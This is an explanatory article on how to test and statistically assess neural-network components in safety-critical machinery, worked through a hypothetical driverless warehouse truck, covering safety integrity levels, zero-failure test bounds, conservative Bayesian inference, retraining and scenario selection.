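# Testing AI in safety-critical industrial machinery when dangerous situations are rare

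## What can go wrong when AI runs or guards a machine, and why does it happen rarely?

Safety-critical machinery, such as presses, cranes, trains, chemical reactors and lift trucks, can injure or kill people when it malfunctions. For decades engineers have guarded it with sensors, relays and short programs that a reviewer could read line by line. Manufacturers now also build in learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues) surveys uses that include robots, railway interlocking (the logic that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track) and driverless industrial trucks.

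In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee concluded that machine perception based on learned components will never be perfect and that designers must plan for its errors. People therefore want to know how often a given machine's errors will hurt someone, but this is hard to measure by testing because situations in which an error could cause injury hardly ever occur.

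### An invented warehouse truck

A hypothetical driverless truck, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. Its cameras feed a neural network, and the truck must stop when the network detects a person in its path. A person steps into the path once per 100 operating hours. A miss occurs when the network does not report the person in time for the truck to stop, and the goal is at most one miss per million operating hours.

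In a million hours people step into the path about 10,000 times, so the network may miss at most one person in 10,000.

### What an error does depends on the component's job

When a learned component controls the machine, its errors can themselves create danger. If the truck's network also picks the speed and route, for example, it could take a corner too fast and drop a stacked load on someone standing beside it. The National Academies raise this worry about controllers that learn by trial and error, which can handle complex machines very well but still become unstable and crash.

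A learned component can instead act as a safety function, which is an action that brings a machine into a safe state or keeps it there, such as stopping the truck when a person steps out. Here the error is failing to respond to a danger that arose elsewhere. If the truck's network cannot recognise a crouching worker, the truck drives normally and nobody notices the defect until someone crouches in front of it. The opposite error, braking for a shadow, mostly wastes time. Safety engineers call a missed stop a dangerous failure and a needless stop a safe failure. *Failures and Failure Classification* (Lundteigen and Rausand) takes this distinction from IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems.

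Some components only advise an operator. A network might read the sensors on a chemical reactor and show the control room a green or red status. If it shows green while the pressure climbs, an operator who has come to rely on it may look elsewhere until it is too late. Human controllers can lose track of a situation and miss signs of a threat anyway, as the National Academies point out. Having a human make the decision seems to make the advice harmless only where the operator has other instruments to check it against and enough time to do so.

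One network can also perform two of these functions. For example, the same camera network can steer the truck and trigger its stop. If that network fails to detect a worker, the truck may steer towards them and will not brake.

### Counting failures by demand and by hour

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act, such as a person in the truck's path. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of university lecture notes on IEC 61508, sorts safety functions by how often demands occur. A function works in low-demand mode if it faces fewer than one demand a year on average, and in high-demand mode if it faces one or more. A function that runs all the time as part of normal operation works in continuous mode. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives machine speed control and furnace burner control as examples of continuous mode.

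Low demand is normal in process plants, where an emergency valve may go years without being needed. Intertek (2026), a certifier, expects this because other protections reduce the demand on each function. By contrast, at one person per 100 hours, the truck faces about 88 demands in a year of round-the-clock work, which puts it well into high-demand mode.

For low-demand functions engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails to act when a demand occurs. Multiplying it by the demand rate gives the rate of hazardous events:

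hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

In Lundteigen's example, a safety function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 faces one demand a year. It fails on average once in 200 demands, so the hazardous event occurs about once every 200 years. For high-demand and continuous functions, engineers instead use the dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per operating hour.

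IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest, and sets a target range for each in one measure or the other. The table follows Lundteigen, except for the risk reduction column (1 divided by the PFD), which comes from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024).

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
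|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The strictest SIL 4 target allows one dangerous failure per billion hours, or roughly one every 114,000 years. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues contrast this with the 99% accuracy considered excellent for ordinary AI. The gap is real, but accuracy is measured per decision and the SIL target per hour, so comparing them requires the demand rate, which is how often the safety function is called on.

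The truck shows how much this matters. Its goal of 10⁻⁶ per hour falls on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and by Lundteigen's habit of taking the stricter level at a border, that makes SIL 2. Now suppose a developer finds that the network catches 99% of people and looks up the resulting PFD of 0.01 in the low-demand column. It falls on the border between the same two levels, so the network appears to match the goal. In fact the truck would miss about 100 people per million hours, a hundred times what the goal allows. The low-demand column is only for functions that face less than one demand a year. (Nor does hitting the right number earn a SIL by itself, since the standard also has requirements for how people specify, build and check the system.)

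### Several things must go wrong at once

Accidents are rare largely because engineers work to prevent them. Where they can, they remove the hazard, for example by putting a fence between the walkway and the truck lane, lowering the top speed, or using a tank strong enough for any pressure the pump can produce. For the hazards that remain, they add layers of protection, which are separate safeguards that can each stop the same accident.

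Lundteigen works through a tank whose outlet valve closes by mistake about once a year, so that pressure builds up. An electronic shutdown function fails in one demand out of 100 and a mechanical relief valve in one out of 10. The tank goes over its pressure limit only if the outlet valve closes and both protections fail:

1 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 per 1,000 years

In a fuller version of the analysis, the estimate was one event in 833 years, against a target of one in 10,000. Adding another function with a PFD of 0.05 brought it to one in 16,667 years. Analysts may credit the plant's ordinary control system with cutting the risk by a factor of ten at most, however well it runs, because a higher figure would treat it as equivalent to a purpose-built safety function. The same limit would apply to a learned controller, even one that steers around people very skilfully.

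Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists independence among the characteristics that a layer should have. If even a small share of failures have a common cause, the result can be far too low. In a worked example from the 61508 Association, either of two shutdown valves can stop the flow. The example's failure data and formulas imply that a single valve tested yearly would fail in about one demand out of 100, and that two fully independent valves would both fail in about one out of 8,000. But the example assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves together, so the pair fails in about one demand out of 950, roughly eight times as often as if the valves were independent.

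Even so, layered protection has a strong record. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The warehouse truck uses the same principle on a smaller scale. A person gets hurt only if they step out, the network misses them, any further safeguard (such as a bumper that cuts the power on contact) fails, and they don't get clear in time.

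Testers also cannot make up for the shortage of dangerous moments by staging them, because nobody may ask a worker to crouch in front of a moving truck to find out whether it brakes. Developers often turn to simulation for such cases, but the National Academies note that simulation brings its own mismatch between training data and the real world.

### Data run out where errors matter most

All this safety work leaves the people who train and test the network with very little data on encounters between trucks and people. If the warehouse runs ten trucks for 5,000 hours each per year, the trucks encounter a person about 500 times in those 50,000 hours. Confirming a miss rate of one in 10,000 by trial alone takes tens of thousands of encounters.

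The 500 encounters are also much alike. In most of them, an upright person in a bright vest crosses a well-lit aisle. Suppose the person in one encounter out of 1,000 is crouching behind a dropped pallet. The whole fleet would record such an encounter about once every two years. If the network misses every such person and nobody else, it still catches 99.9% of people, but the truck misses ten people per million hours, ten times the goal. Adding more ordinary driving to the training data helps slowly, because it adds only about one such person for every 999 others.

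Training tends to make the imbalance worse. The National Academies explain that statistical learning achieves a low overall error rate partly by accepting more errors on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones. Dietterich (2025) points out in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that the statistical guarantees for such learning cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs in real operation are concentrated where the training data are sparse, the error can be arbitrarily large. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a system will handle rare cases, such as the crouching worker, correctly.

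### Failure with no part broken

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware faults from systematic faults. A random hardware fault comes from wear or physical chance, as when a camera fails or a relay sticks. These faults occur at a fairly steady rate over most of a part's life, so engineers can take the rate from a data handbook and calculate a PFD, as with the shutdown valves. A systematic fault is in a design, a program or a trained model, and it causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Rausand describes it as a fault with no preceding hardware failure.

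The network's failure to detect crouching workers is a systematic fault. The cameras and chips work correctly, but the network never learned how to handle that image, and an ordinary network will give the same wrong answer each time it gets the same input. The National Academies list several causes. The training data may have gaps, or the people who labelled the images may have missed someone. The network may also have learned to rely on an accidental cue, as one system for telling bears from dogs did with snow in the background. And some workplaces keep producing things that no training set contained, even within the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

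The usual hardware remedies do not work for this kind of fault. Technicians find a stuck valve by operating it on purpose in a proof test. A textbook chapter from NTNU explains that without such a test, a dangerous fault that automatic diagnostics miss stays hidden until a demand occurs. A morning check in which a colleague stands upright in front of the parked truck would reveal a dead camera, but not whether the system detects someone crouching. Adding a second camera with a copy of the same network would protect against the loss of one camera, but both copies would share the blind spot and fail together every time.

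The network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness in its failures comes from what the cameras happen to see in the warehouse. If one encounter in 10,000 falls into a blind spot, the PFD is one in 10,000. The PFD therefore depends on the warehouse as well as the truck. A new night shift or a switch to dark uniforms can multiply it within a day, even if the truck and its software don't change.

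## How much failure-free testing would show that dangerous failures are rare?

The direct way to check whether the truck meets its goal of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters is to let it work and count the encounters and misses. If the network misses no one, we can rule out only miss rates high enough to make that result very unlikely, so we can't conclude that it will never miss anyone.

### The zero-failure bound

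Call p the probability that the network misses the person in any one encounter. Assume for now that p stays the same throughout the test and that encounters are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in the next. The network then detects the person in one encounter with probability 1 − p, and in n encounters in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A network that misses one person in 100 has a 90% chance of completing 10 encounters without a miss, so 10 encounters without a miss are weak evidence of a low miss rate. Its chance of completing 300 without a miss is about 5%. Statisticians therefore say that 300 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate, p, is below 1 in 100. The 95% describes the test, which a network with a higher miss rate would fail at least 95% of the time.

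To find the number for any other target, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure, which supports 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000.

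A single miss makes the test longer. The tester now has to work out how likely a bad network would be to have at most one miss, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. That probability does not fall to 5% until n reaches about 4.7/p. For the truck, p is 1 in 10,000 and an encounter occurs once per 100 hours:

| Misses during the test | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Operating hours | Years for one truck, day and night |
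|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.0 million | 342 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 4.7 million | 541 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 million | 719 |

The ten-truck warehouse, with its 500 encounters a year, would need 60 years even if nothing went wrong.

Testers have to decide the rule for passing before they start. If they plan for 30,000 clean encounters but extend the test to 47,400 after one miss, a truck exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A truck that meets the goal can also fail the test. If its true miss rate is one in 30,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of 30,000 clean encounters. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a truck that is much better than the goal.

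The same arithmetic became well known through road vehicles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive non-stop for about 12.5 years, covering 275 million miles, without a death. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

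Testing more vehicles at once shortens the test. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculated that 10,000 cars could complete in six weeks the testing that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. If 600 trucks each worked 5,000 hours a year, they would collect the 3 million hours in one year. But a fleet of that size would already be in service, and if the miss rate were ten times the goal, those trucks would miss about 30 people during the test.

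### Staging the encounters

Testers could pull a dummy into the truck's path, record whether the truck stops and reset the scene, instead of waiting 100 hours for each person to appear. At two minutes per run, 30,000 runs would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of ordinary working weeks, which is expensive but feasible.

The result applies to the real warehouse only if the staged encounters represent the real ones. In statistical terms, testers must draw them from the operational profile, which is the probability with which each situation occurs in real use. Take again the network that misses every crouching person, where one person in 1,000 crouches. If testers draw poses at their real frequency, about 30 of the 30,000 dummies will crouch, and the network has practically no chance of passing. If they use only upright dummies, it passes every time, however many runs they do. (Whether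 a dummy looks enough like a person to the network is a separate difficulty.)

Testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each run succeeded, which software engineers call an oracle. If the oracle overlooks one real miss among the 30,000 runs, the record supports a miss rate of about one in 6,300, not one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast, cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle can matter more than the number of tests.

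### Targets far beyond the truck's

The truck's goal is modest by the standards of aircraft. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure:

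| Units on test at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short to be convincing, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence would require testing three times as long without a failure.

Engineers might hope to save time by repairing faults as tests reveal them and extrapolating the improvement with a reliability growth model. Such a model fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the failure rate of the latest version without a new test of that version.

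Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one fault removed to under 0.001 with six removed. A program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the aircraft target. Even if the trend continued exactly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults and would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to cause a failure. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

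Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early in testing, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused failures, and each takes longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows this effect in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

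Most growth models also assume that repairs work. A repair that adds a new fault can make the system worse, and nobody can put a limit in advance on how much worse. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied growth models to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from Waymo's cars, and judged that the models could still help developers plan further tests. Predicting roughly when the next take-over will occur is much easier than showing that deaths are extremely rare.

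### The exception for rare demands

Butler and Finelli allow one way out. A flight controller processes inputs many times a second, and each input is another chance to fail. A system that receives few inputs has fewer chances, so each may carry a higher failure probability. If K is the number of inputs per hour, t the mission length in hours, P the permitted failure probability for the mission and R the time that one test takes, then

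expected test time ≈ R × K × t / P

If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is still a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in 10 hours, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs 31.7 years, one that receives an input a day needs 1.32 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days.

They warn against reading too much into these figures. The application fixes the input rate, so a tester cannot lower it. Systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone or something must check every answer. They also consider such systems different from the real-time software their paper is about.

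The exception is quite important for industrial shutdown functions, though. Suppose a function must shut down a reactor about once a year, with a permitted PFD of 1 in 1,000. Engineers would need to watch the plant for 3,000 years to confirm this. But they can instead feed the function 3,000 simulated emergencies, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. A test of whether the function acts when needed can leave out the months between demands, provided that each simulated emergency reproduces whatever in the plant's recent history affects the response.

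Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its software-based primary protection system originally had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no worse than 10⁻⁴, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The licensing team reviewed the safety case for the wider plant and found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the program. Testers ran large numbers of statistically representative demands only after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

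Even fast testing can take too long. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 paper, the protection system of a reactor then proposed for the UK needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no worse than 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating that would take 3 billion failure-free tests, or 95 years at one test a second. They say some readers wrongly attribute to them a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, on what anyone can demonstrate. The lowest PFD that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

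The exception applies to the warehouse truck when its network acts only as a safety function, because the network can miss a person only when one is present. If the network also steers, it can make a dangerous error in any second of driving, so testers also have to cover ordinary operation and can't skip the long periods when nobody is present.

### What a clean record predicts

A warehouse manager would probably ask how likely the truck is to get through the next year without a miss. A 95% confidence bound does not directly answer that question, but Littlewood and Strigini answered it in 1993 with Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the results.

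To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, they made every failure rate λ equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ clean hours the assessor weights each rate by that amount. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over all these weighted rates gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a miss, the truck has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

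After 3 million failure-free hours, the same calculation gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is below one per million hours, which agrees with the zero-failure bound. The chance of another 3 million failure-free hours is only 50%, because a rate of one miss every few million hours remains quite plausible.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that an assessor with no prior knowledge is not very realistic, so they also considered one with prior beliefs. This assessor sees 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one example, the assessor must already have put that chance at 45.8% before the test began, and in another, at 49.9%. A thousand hours of testing barely affects a claim about a million, so nearly all the confidence must come from something other than the test.

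### Starting from justified confidence

Assessors usually have other evidence, such as design reviews, simulation results and experience with similar products, but it is hard to turn this evidence into a prior distribution. Few people can say how plausible they find every possible miss rate, and choosing a curve for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody has justified. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

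Conservative Bayesian inference, whose basis Bishop and colleagues set out in 2011, is the best answer so far to this problem. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most one in 100,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion after the test, so that no hidden assumption can make the system look safer than the evidence allows.

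Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the case in which the assessor wants high confidence in a bound p. Let θ be the prior confidence that the true rate is no worse than some stricter figure ε. After a clean test, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Systems just above p do the most damage to the claim because they are unacceptable but still pass many tests, whereas a much worse system would soon fail. For 95% confidence the number of clean trials comes to

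n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. For the truck, with p at one in 10,000 and ε at one in 100,000, this gives:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed to claim at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior belief in the system's safety cuts the test to just over a quarter of the usual 30,000, and weak belief nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with Kalra and Paddock's road figures. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues also note that vehicles in restricted industrial settings may have much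 easier targets. For a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is ten times lower would need fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure.

The last row of the truck table shows that someone who is sure enough beforehand needs no testing at all, so the source of that prior confidence matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as claimed. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if we start from ignorance and then see n successes in n projects, the expected chance of success in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90% this way, the truck's maker would need eight earlier products that all achieved one miss in 100,000. Confirming that rate for just one of them would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss. The maker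 would also have to show that the new network resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and there is no accepted measure of such similarity.

Prior confidence is easier to justify for something simpler than a neural network. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the 90% confidence could come partly from conventional safety subsystems that stop the vehicle and that engineers can check by established methods. A bumper switch might justify similar confidence in the truck. But that confidence would apply to the whole truck, including the switch, and would not show that the network alone meets the goal.

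With this method, if an assessor states only how confident they are that the failure rate is at most ε, no number of failure-free encounters can support a claim that the rate is below ε. Bishop and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the assessor also gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. They have in mind a very simple design whose correctness has been formally checked. Such a probability seems hard to justify for a camera network, given the National Academies committee's view that learned perception will never be perfect.

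The benefit of a strong prior can disappear after one failure. In Zhao and colleagues' road example with one death, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, while a Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally plausible requires 1.15 billion. The assessor had said only that the rate was probably very low, which includes rates so close to zero that a death would be almost impossible. Under the most pessimistic reading of that belief, the death is therefore strong evidence that the belief was wrong.

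### When encounters are alike or conditions change

Every figure so far rests on independent trials with a constant failure probability. In a warehouse both assumptions are doubtful.

The camera may take 50 pictures of a worker crossing the aisle, but they count as one trial because they show the same person in the same light. Whole encounters can also fail to be independent if testers reuse a few dummies and positions. If every scene runs ten times with practically the same images, the 30,000 runs contain only 3,000 independent trials, which support a miss rate of one in 1,000. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) say that independence is "only approximate, at best" for a monitor that makes repeated decisions during a journey.

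Assessors can include doubt about whether test runs are independent in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to runs in which a failure changes the chance that the next run fails too. The assessor also states how confident they are that such dependence exists. This avoids assuming that the runs are independent, but someone has to justify the assessor's stated confidence.

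The records may be too coarse to separate missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that count both simply as failures, and found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the truck, a log entry that reads "detection error" could mean that it missed a worker or that it stopped needlessly for a shadow. Needless stops are also hard to identify afterwards, because someone must work out what would have happened if the truck had not braked.

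A constant p also requires a stable environment. Over the 60 years that ten trucks would need, the warehouse would change its lighting, shelving, shifts and uniforms many times. Collecting data from many warehouses at once shortens the period, but the pooled data support a claim only about the average miss rate across those sites. One site with dark uniforms could be far worse than the average. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers could not calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure probability changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

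### Retraining the network

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software that the claim is about. But developers of learned components expect to retrain them, often because a test or an incident has revealed a fault.

Suppose the truck's network misses a crouching worker at encounter 20,000. If the developer leaves the network unchanged, the test must run for another 27,400 encounters, for a total of 47,400. If the developer adds pictures of crouching people and retrains the network, the test must start again and run for 30,000 encounters. Retraining is obviously the right thing to do for the workers, but this way of counting discards all the evidence collected before it.

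Such strictness is justified because the effects of retraining are hard to trace. In a conventional program, a reviewer can often trace which functions a one-line correction affects. Retraining adjusts many numerical weights, and the same weights help to process every image. A network that has learned to recognise crouching people may therefore start to miss someone it used to detect, perhaps a person carrying a large box. Developers can look for such losses by replaying recordings of the earlier encounters through the new network. This is well worth doing, but it covers only the people in the recordings, and any recordings used in the retraining no longer count as a fair test.

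Zhao and colleagues propose a way to carry over part of the evidence. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again looks for the most pessimistic beliefs that fit. In their road example the old version had 69 million clean miles, just enough for its own claim. Applying their formula to the truck, with 8,300 clean encounters for the old network and 90% prior confidence in it, gives a similar pattern:

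| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra clean miles in the road example | Extra clean encounters for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,400 |
| 80% | 170 million | 21,900 |

At 80%, the new version needs far more testing than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong direct grounds for trusting the old version but can judge the new one only by comparison with it. Past a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version can even increase the testing that the new one needs. Those miles make it more likely that the old version was excellent, but they do nothing to rule out that retraining made it worse.

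So the method helps a lot when the developer can justify 99% confidence, but very little at 80%. Justifying 99% for a retrained network is difficult because the faults are too rare to show up in an ordinary comparison of the two versions. The same reasoning applies if the network is unchanged but the truck moves to another warehouse. In that case, φ is the confidence that the new site is no harder than the old one.

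Other proposals reduce how much evidence a change puts at risk. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes a method that automatically highlights some of the evidence a change may invalidate, so that engineers know what to re-examine. For example, retraining the network would invalidate the count of failure-free encounters but might leave evidence about the truck's brakes valid.

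Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer releases a system in stages and claims only a short period of safe operation at a time. Short claims are easier to support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even an assessor with no prior knowledge can expect any failure-free period to be followed by another one tenth as long, with a probability of about 91%. The retrained truck could start on a few quiet aisles and move to busier ones as its record grows. People on those first aisles would need some other protection while the network has almost no record of its own.

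## How is a manageable set of test scenarios chosen?

If testers draw staged encounters at random from real use, the warehouse truck will face a crouching worker only about once in 1,000 runs. Engineers therefore also choose some scenarios themselves, but they can't test every combination of conditions. Suppose twelve conditions affect whether the network detects someone: the person's pose, clothing, speed, distance, position across the aisle and how much of their body is hidden, the height and direction of the sun, the brightness of the lamps, the wetness of the floor, the truck's speed and the height of its load. With only five values for each condition, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations, which would take 464 years to test at one minute each.

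Engineers call this growth combinatorial explosion, because each added condition multiplies the total. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each. It has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, while most budgets allow a few hundred tests. Camera images vary far more. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10<sup>24,000</sup> possible versions. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but real warehouse scenes also differ in many ways that a list of twelve conditions leaves out.

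### From the warehouse to a single test

Engineers start by writing down the operating domain, the conditions in which the truck should work. For this truck, they might list dry indoor aisles, adults on foot, a top speed of 2 metres per second, and light from lamps and open loading doors. If they forget the doors, no later step will produce a test with low sun shining through them. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) warn in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that a written operating domain may not capture every possible scenario.

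Engineers next identify the hazards and what could trigger them. Here, the hazard is that the truck hits someone. Working backwards, engineers ask what could keep the network from reporting a person in time. They might list an unusual pose, an object in front of the person and glare in the camera. These are called triggering conditions in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about dangers that can arise even when no part is broken. According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers can find them with fault trees, analysis of component failures or simulation. A condition may be dangerous only in combination with another. For example, an obstacle in one spot may endanger a robot only if other obstacles stand in particular places.

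The engineers then describe dangerous situations in ordinary words. These descriptions are called functional scenarios. One for the truck might be: "A worker crouches behind a dropped pallet in the truck's lane while low sun shines through the loading door ahead."

A test crew or simulator needs more detail than that sentence gives, so the engineers formalise it. They fix the order of events (the truck turns into the aisle and drives straight at constant speed, then the worker comes into view) and name every quantity. Giving each quantity a range turns the description into a logical scenario. Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete scenario, which the crew or simulator can run.

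| Quantity | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Truck speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Distance at which the worker comes into view | 2.5 to 10 m | 4 m |
| Share of the worker's body behind the pallet | 20% to 80% | 50% |
| Height of the sun above the horizon | 0° to 30° | 10° |
| Direction of the sun from the truck's heading | 60° left to 60° right | straight ahead |

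Sometimes values from different ranges can't occur together. For example, a low morning sun never shines through a west-facing loading door, so testing that combination wastes time.

Finally, the engineers define a pass before running the test. Suppose the truck takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, it needs 2 metres to stop. If it must also stop at least half a metre short of the worker, the network has to report the worker while they are still 2.5 metres away. In the concrete scenario, the network has 0.75 seconds to do this after the worker comes into view.

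A stop doesn't prove that the network detected the worker, because the truck may have braked for the pallet. If so, it might not stop for a worker crouching behind something flat that it can drive over. The criterion should therefore also require the log to show that the network detected a person in time. Testers also need some scenes with nobody in the lane, since a truck that never moved would pass all the others.

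### Picking the values

Testers often choose boundary values, which are at or near the points where the right outcome changes or the range ends. For the truck, they would place the worker at 2.5 metres, just beyond 2.5 metres and at 10 metres. They can also look for the distance at which the network stops detecting the worker. If it detects the worker at 3 metres and misses them at 5, a test at 4 metres narrows down where the change occurs. This works well if there is only one change, but a network may detect the worker at 3 metres, miss them at 4 and detect them again at 4.5.

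Expert judgement helps because people who work in the aisles know where their colleagues crouch, for example to read a label on a bottom shelf. But experts tend to think of what makes a person hard for humans to see. A network that relies on bright vests may miss someone in plain view who isn't wearing one, and few people would think of testing that.

Incident and near-miss records can add events that nobody imagined. But they cover only events that happened and that someone wrote down. If the truck fails to detect a crouching worker who then gets out of the way, there may be no record. Testers can get more from each record by varying it, for instance by replaying a near miss with a different sun angle or a taller load.

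### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing replaces the impossible goal of trying every combination with a smaller one, which is to try every combination of any two conditions, or any three. Here is the method for three conditions with two values each. There are eight full combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | Pose | Light | View of the worker |
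|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upright | lamps | clear |
| 2 | upright | low sun | half hidden |
| 3 | crouching | lamps | half hidden |
| 4 | crouching | low sun | clear |

The tests include a crouching worker in low sun, a crouching worker who is half hidden, and a half-hidden worker in low sun, but no test combines all three conditions. A network that fails only when all three coincide would therefore pass every test.

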